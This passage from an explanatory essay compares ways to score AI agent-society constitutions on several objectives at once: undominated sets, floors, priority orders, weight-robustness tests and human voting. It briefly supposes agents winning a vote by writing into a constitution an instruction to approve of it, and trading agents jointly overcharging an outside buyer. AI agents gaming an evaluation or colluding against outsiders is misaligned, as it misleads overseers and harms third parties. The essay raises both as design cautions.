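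*MOAE* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to improve a single agent's working instructions on three objectives, which are task performance, the quality of the steps the agent takes, and safety. The program first runs the agent once with default instructions. Then, for each objective, it picks the kept candidate that does best on that objective, and a language model rewrites that candidate's instructions using notes on what went wrong. Two rounds require 1 + 3 × 2 = 7 runs.

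Jiang and colleagues point out that the kept set doesn't identify a winner, so they add a final selection rule. It rejects any candidate that did worse than the first run on task performance or safety, then picks the remaining one with the best steps, using safety and then task performance to break ties. On a travel-planning test, the chosen candidates beat the original agent on all three objectives. They also had better task performance and better steps than candidates from a fixed-weight search with the same number of runs. But the final rule put the quality of the steps first for every method, while the weighted search had maximised a different objective, so a different final rule might have narrowed the gap.

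Keeping undominated candidates requires no extra runs, but one lucky result on one metric can be enough for a candidate to survive, whereas under a weighted sum it would have to be lucky overall. With two games per constitution, the set would soon fill with candidates that were merely lucky, and the researcher would need to replay its members before showing them to anyone.

The constitution search of Kumar and colleagues also keeps a varied collection, but it sorts constitutions into a grid of 64 cells by their number of rules and their Stability Score, and keeps the best one in each cell. Suppose one constitution has productivity of 0.3 and no conflict, and another has productivity of 0.5 and conflict of 0.5, each with two survivors. Both score 0.25. If they also have the same number of rules, they fall in the same cell and the search keeps only one of them. Sorting by productivity and conflict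 instead would keep both and require no more games.

### Floors and priority orders

Another method limits the trades a search may make. The researcher sets a minimum for survival and a maximum for conflict, and counts output only among constitutions that meet both:

maximise E[P] subject to E[V] ≥ v and E[C] ≤ c,

where P, V and C are productivity, survival and conflict, and v and c are the limits. If the mill must keep at least six agents alive on average, A is out and C wins with 110 sacks. With a floor of seven, B wins.

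A floor on an average can still allow bad runs. Constitution B averages seven survivors, but one of its two runs ended with six, so it would fail if the floor of seven applied to every run. A floor also gives no credit for exceeding it. With a floor of six, B's seventh survivor would not offset C's extra 20 sacks. If no candidate can meet the floor, the search cannot tell which candidates are better. In the 80-turn grid world, where every society died out, any floor on survival would have excluded every constitution. A researcher can avoid this problem by ranking failing candidates by how far they fall short.

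A priority order goes further and ranks the metrics themselves. The strict version compares candidates on survival and uses flour only to break ties. Averages over several games seldom tie exactly, so the second metric would hardly ever matter. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, give a version with tolerances. The researcher takes the objectives in order and, at each one, keeps

Πᵢ₊₁ = {π in Πᵢ : max Jᵢ − Jᵢ(π) ≤ εᵢ}.

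Here Πᵢ is the set of policies still under consideration, Jᵢ(π) is how well policy π does on objective i, the maximum is the best result in that set, and εᵢ is the tolerance.

Suppose survival comes first in the mill and flour second. With a tolerance of zero, B wins. If the tolerance is one agent, then B, C and D remain, and C wins because it has the most flour. With a tolerance of two, A wins. The tolerance determines the result, just as a weight would, so the researcher has to justify it as they would a weight.

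Tolerances, like min-max scaling, let a poor candidate affect the choice between two others. Suppose the search finds a constitution E that keeps all eight agents alive but produces only 20 sacks. With a tolerance of one, the cut-off rises from six survivors to seven, so C no longer qualifies and B wins. With a fixed floor of six, C would still win.

A search over constitutions can apply this filter to its list of candidates, but a robot or a car has a continuous range of possible policies, and applying the filter to all of them is usually impractical. Qiu and colleagues therefore enforce the priority order at each step of learning. The program computes each objective's gradient, the change to the policy that would improve that objective fastest. It then adjusts the lowest-priority objective's gradient as little as possible so that, to a first approximation, the resulting change harms none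 of the other objectives.

For example, suppose a car's controller has two adjustable numbers, and raising the first makes collisions less likely. The gradient for speed is (−1, 2), so following it would lower the first number by one and raise the second by two. The program applies (0, 2) instead, which keeps the part of the speed improvement that doesn't reduce safety.

This rule protects safety but may never improve it. At each step, the program therefore randomly picks how many of the top objectives to consider and works on the lowest of those, so that no objective is left out.

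In a simulated two-dimensional navigation task, the method performed better and more steadily than two earlier methods for learning with priorities. Its proof guarantees only that learning will settle on an optimum, possibly a local one. The test used a single simple agent, so it shows that priorities can work in training but provides little evidence about societies.

Qiu and colleagues object to using extreme weights to imitate a priority order, because finding the weights takes many training runs and they still don't guarantee the order. In the mill, even ignoring theft, survival would need more than eight times the weight given to flour for one life to outweigh any possible difference in output.

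### Testing a ranking over many weights

A researcher who keeps the weighted sum can still check which comparisons depend on the exact weights. Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, start from agreed lower and upper limits on each metric's weight. A comparison between two candidates is robust if the same one scores at least as high as the other under every set of weights within those limits.

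There are infinitely many such sets, but only a few need checking. The difference between two weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so it reaches its highest and lowest values at the corners of the permitted region. With three metrics and limits of one-sixth and one-half, the corners are the six ways of assigning the weights 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. For the mill they give:

| Weight on flour | Weight on survival | Weight on absence of theft | B's lead over A | B's lead over C |
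|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | −0.042 | 0.008 |
| 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | −0.058 | 0.004 |
| 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0.050 | 0.046 |
| 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 0.017 | 0.038 |
| 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.125 | 0.079 |
| 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.108 | 0.075 |

B beats C at every corner, and therefore under all the permitted weights, even though B doesn't dominate C, which produces more flour. Whether B beats A depends on which of the permitted weights are used. Anyone who accepts these limits on the weights can drop C, but still has to choose between A and B on other grounds.

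Seth and McGillivray applied the test to changes in the Human Development Index for 123 countries between 1980 and 2013. They allowed health and education weights from 0.1 to 0.7 and income weights from 0.05 to 0.9. Between 1980 and 1985, the arithmetic version of the index rose in 111 countries, but the rise was robust in only 78. Over six successive periods, only 33 countries had a robust improvement every time. The figure for the geometric version was 36. (The test works for a geometric mean too, since its logarithm is a weighted sum.)

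These limits are wide, and the result depends on them. Seth and McGillivray cite an earlier study in which more than 90 per cent of comparisons between countries were robust when each weight had to lie between a quarter and a half. Another study they cite varied the normalisation and the method of combining the metrics as well as the weights, and found that nearly 75 per cent of comparisons could be reversed. A ranking that holds when only the weights change may therefore still depend on the minimum or maximum value used to normalise a metric.

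The test needs no new games, but it often finds no winner. One could set an optimiser to replace its current best constitution only when another beats it at every corner. In the mill, the search would then end with whichever of A and B it found first.

### Letting people vote on the rules

A researcher can let people experience the results and vote, instead of asking them for weights. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) did this in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, using an investment game for groups of four. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10. Players chose how much to put into a shared fund, which grew by 60 per cent, and a redistribution rule divided the proceeds. The researchers wanted an AI system to find the rule that people liked best.

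They first recorded people playing and voting, and trained neural networks to imitate them. A second AI system then learned, by trial and error, a rule that won as many of the imitators' votes as possible. Finally, new groups of people played ten rounds under this rule and ten under a rival, in varying order, and voted on which to play again for money. A rule's chance of selection equalled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their own preference. The AI-designed rule won overall against every rival:

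| Rival rule | Votes for the AI-designed rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for everyone | 66.2% |
| Shares in proportion to coins contributed | 60.8% |
| Shares in proportion to the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 54.5% |
| A rule trained on simulated players who maximise their own earnings | 57.2% |
| People who had practised dividing the fund for about an hour | 62.4% |

The winning rule mostly rewards players for the fraction of their coins they contribute, but returns almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half. It balanced total earnings and equality well, though nobody had set a weight for either. Its narrowest win was against the rule that rewards the fraction contributed without this penalty, and in the most unequal games it did not reliably beat that rule.

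Koster and colleagues warn that majority voting can favour the many at the expense of the few. When coins were unequal in their game, the rule trained on self-interested players paid mostly the three poorer players, who had enough votes to win. The richer player soon stopped contributing, everyone earned less, and people preferred the other rule. The richer player's ability to withhold contributions limited how far the majority could benefit at that player's expense, but a minority with nothing to withhold would not have this protection.

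A majority vote also combines preferences, giving each voter equal weight and ignoring how strongly anyone feels. This approach requires far more resources than changing a formula. The first three experiments had 4,776 participants, and training the AI system used about 4,000 further sets of pilot data.

*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of later work, describes a method that doesn't need researchers to invent rival rules. People play under two copies of a random rule and vote between them. The program learns from their play and votes, trains a better rule, and tests two copies of it on new people. After about seven cycles, the resulting rule was more popular than strong alternatives designed by people. The review also lists unsolved problems: participants who know their behaviour will train the system may act strategically to influence it, somebody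 has to decide whose votes count, and the method leaves out the discussion that normally comes before a vote.

For an agent society, the voters could be its owners, customers or anyone else affected by the results. The agents can also vote, as they did in the experiment by Niranjani and colleagues, but a constitution could then win simply by including an instruction to approve of it.

### Stating the assumption behind the score

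Hall and colleagues keep a single score but ask designers to derive it in four steps and publish the assumptions along with the result. The designer identifies what each agent gains or loses, decides which comparisons between agents are meaningful, sets the remaining parameters, and then optimises and reports. The trading game of Niranjani and colleagues, in which each agent has a private list of goods it needs, is a useful test case for these steps.

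**What each agent gains or loses.** A trader's welfare could be the share of its list that it has obtained by the end of its life. Refusing a bad bargain would not lower a trader's welfare under this measure, whereas the Stability Score counts a rejected offer as conflict.

**Which comparisons are meaningful.** Adding the traders' gains is reasonable if the researcher designed all the lists to be equally valuable. If each list is a different customer's order, of unknown worth, only the product is safe. A researcher who can tell only which trader is worse off should use the rule for the worst-off. An invented example with three traders shows how much depends on the answer:

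| | Shares of the three lists obtained | Sum of gains | Worst-off trader | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 | | | |
| First constitution | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.030 |
| Second constitution | 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.036 |

The first constitution scores higher on the sum and on the welfare of the worst-off trader, and the second scores higher on the product. If the third trader's list were worth three times as much as the others, the second constitution would have the higher sum, 1.8 to 1.4, and would still have the higher product.

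None of the three traders in this example has a special claim, so they get equal weight. A trader acting for three customers could reasonably count three times, which means cubing its gain when the objective is a product.

The table uses the goods each trader started with as the benchmark for the product, which suits a market where anyone can decline to trade. Hall and colleagues require every outcome under consideration to be better for every agent than the benchmark. That may fail here, because the Overseer can remove a trader before its first deal, which would make the product zero. Using an empty list of goods as the benchmark would avoid this as long as every trader starts with something it needs. But the products would then be 0.336 and 0.225, and the first constitution would win. The researcher therefore has to justify the benchmark as carefully as a weight.

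**Optimise and report.** The researcher would run the search with the chosen formula and state the assumptions behind it. For example, they might say that the traders' gains are not comparable because nobody knows what their lists are worth, that gains are measured from the starting goods, and that no trader has priority. A critic can dispute each of these assumptions with facts about the market, which is hard to do with a weight of 0.3.

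The procedure can't correct an omission in its first step. If the traders jointly overcharge a buyer outside the market, the buyer's loss affects the score only if the researcher included the buyer among the agents.
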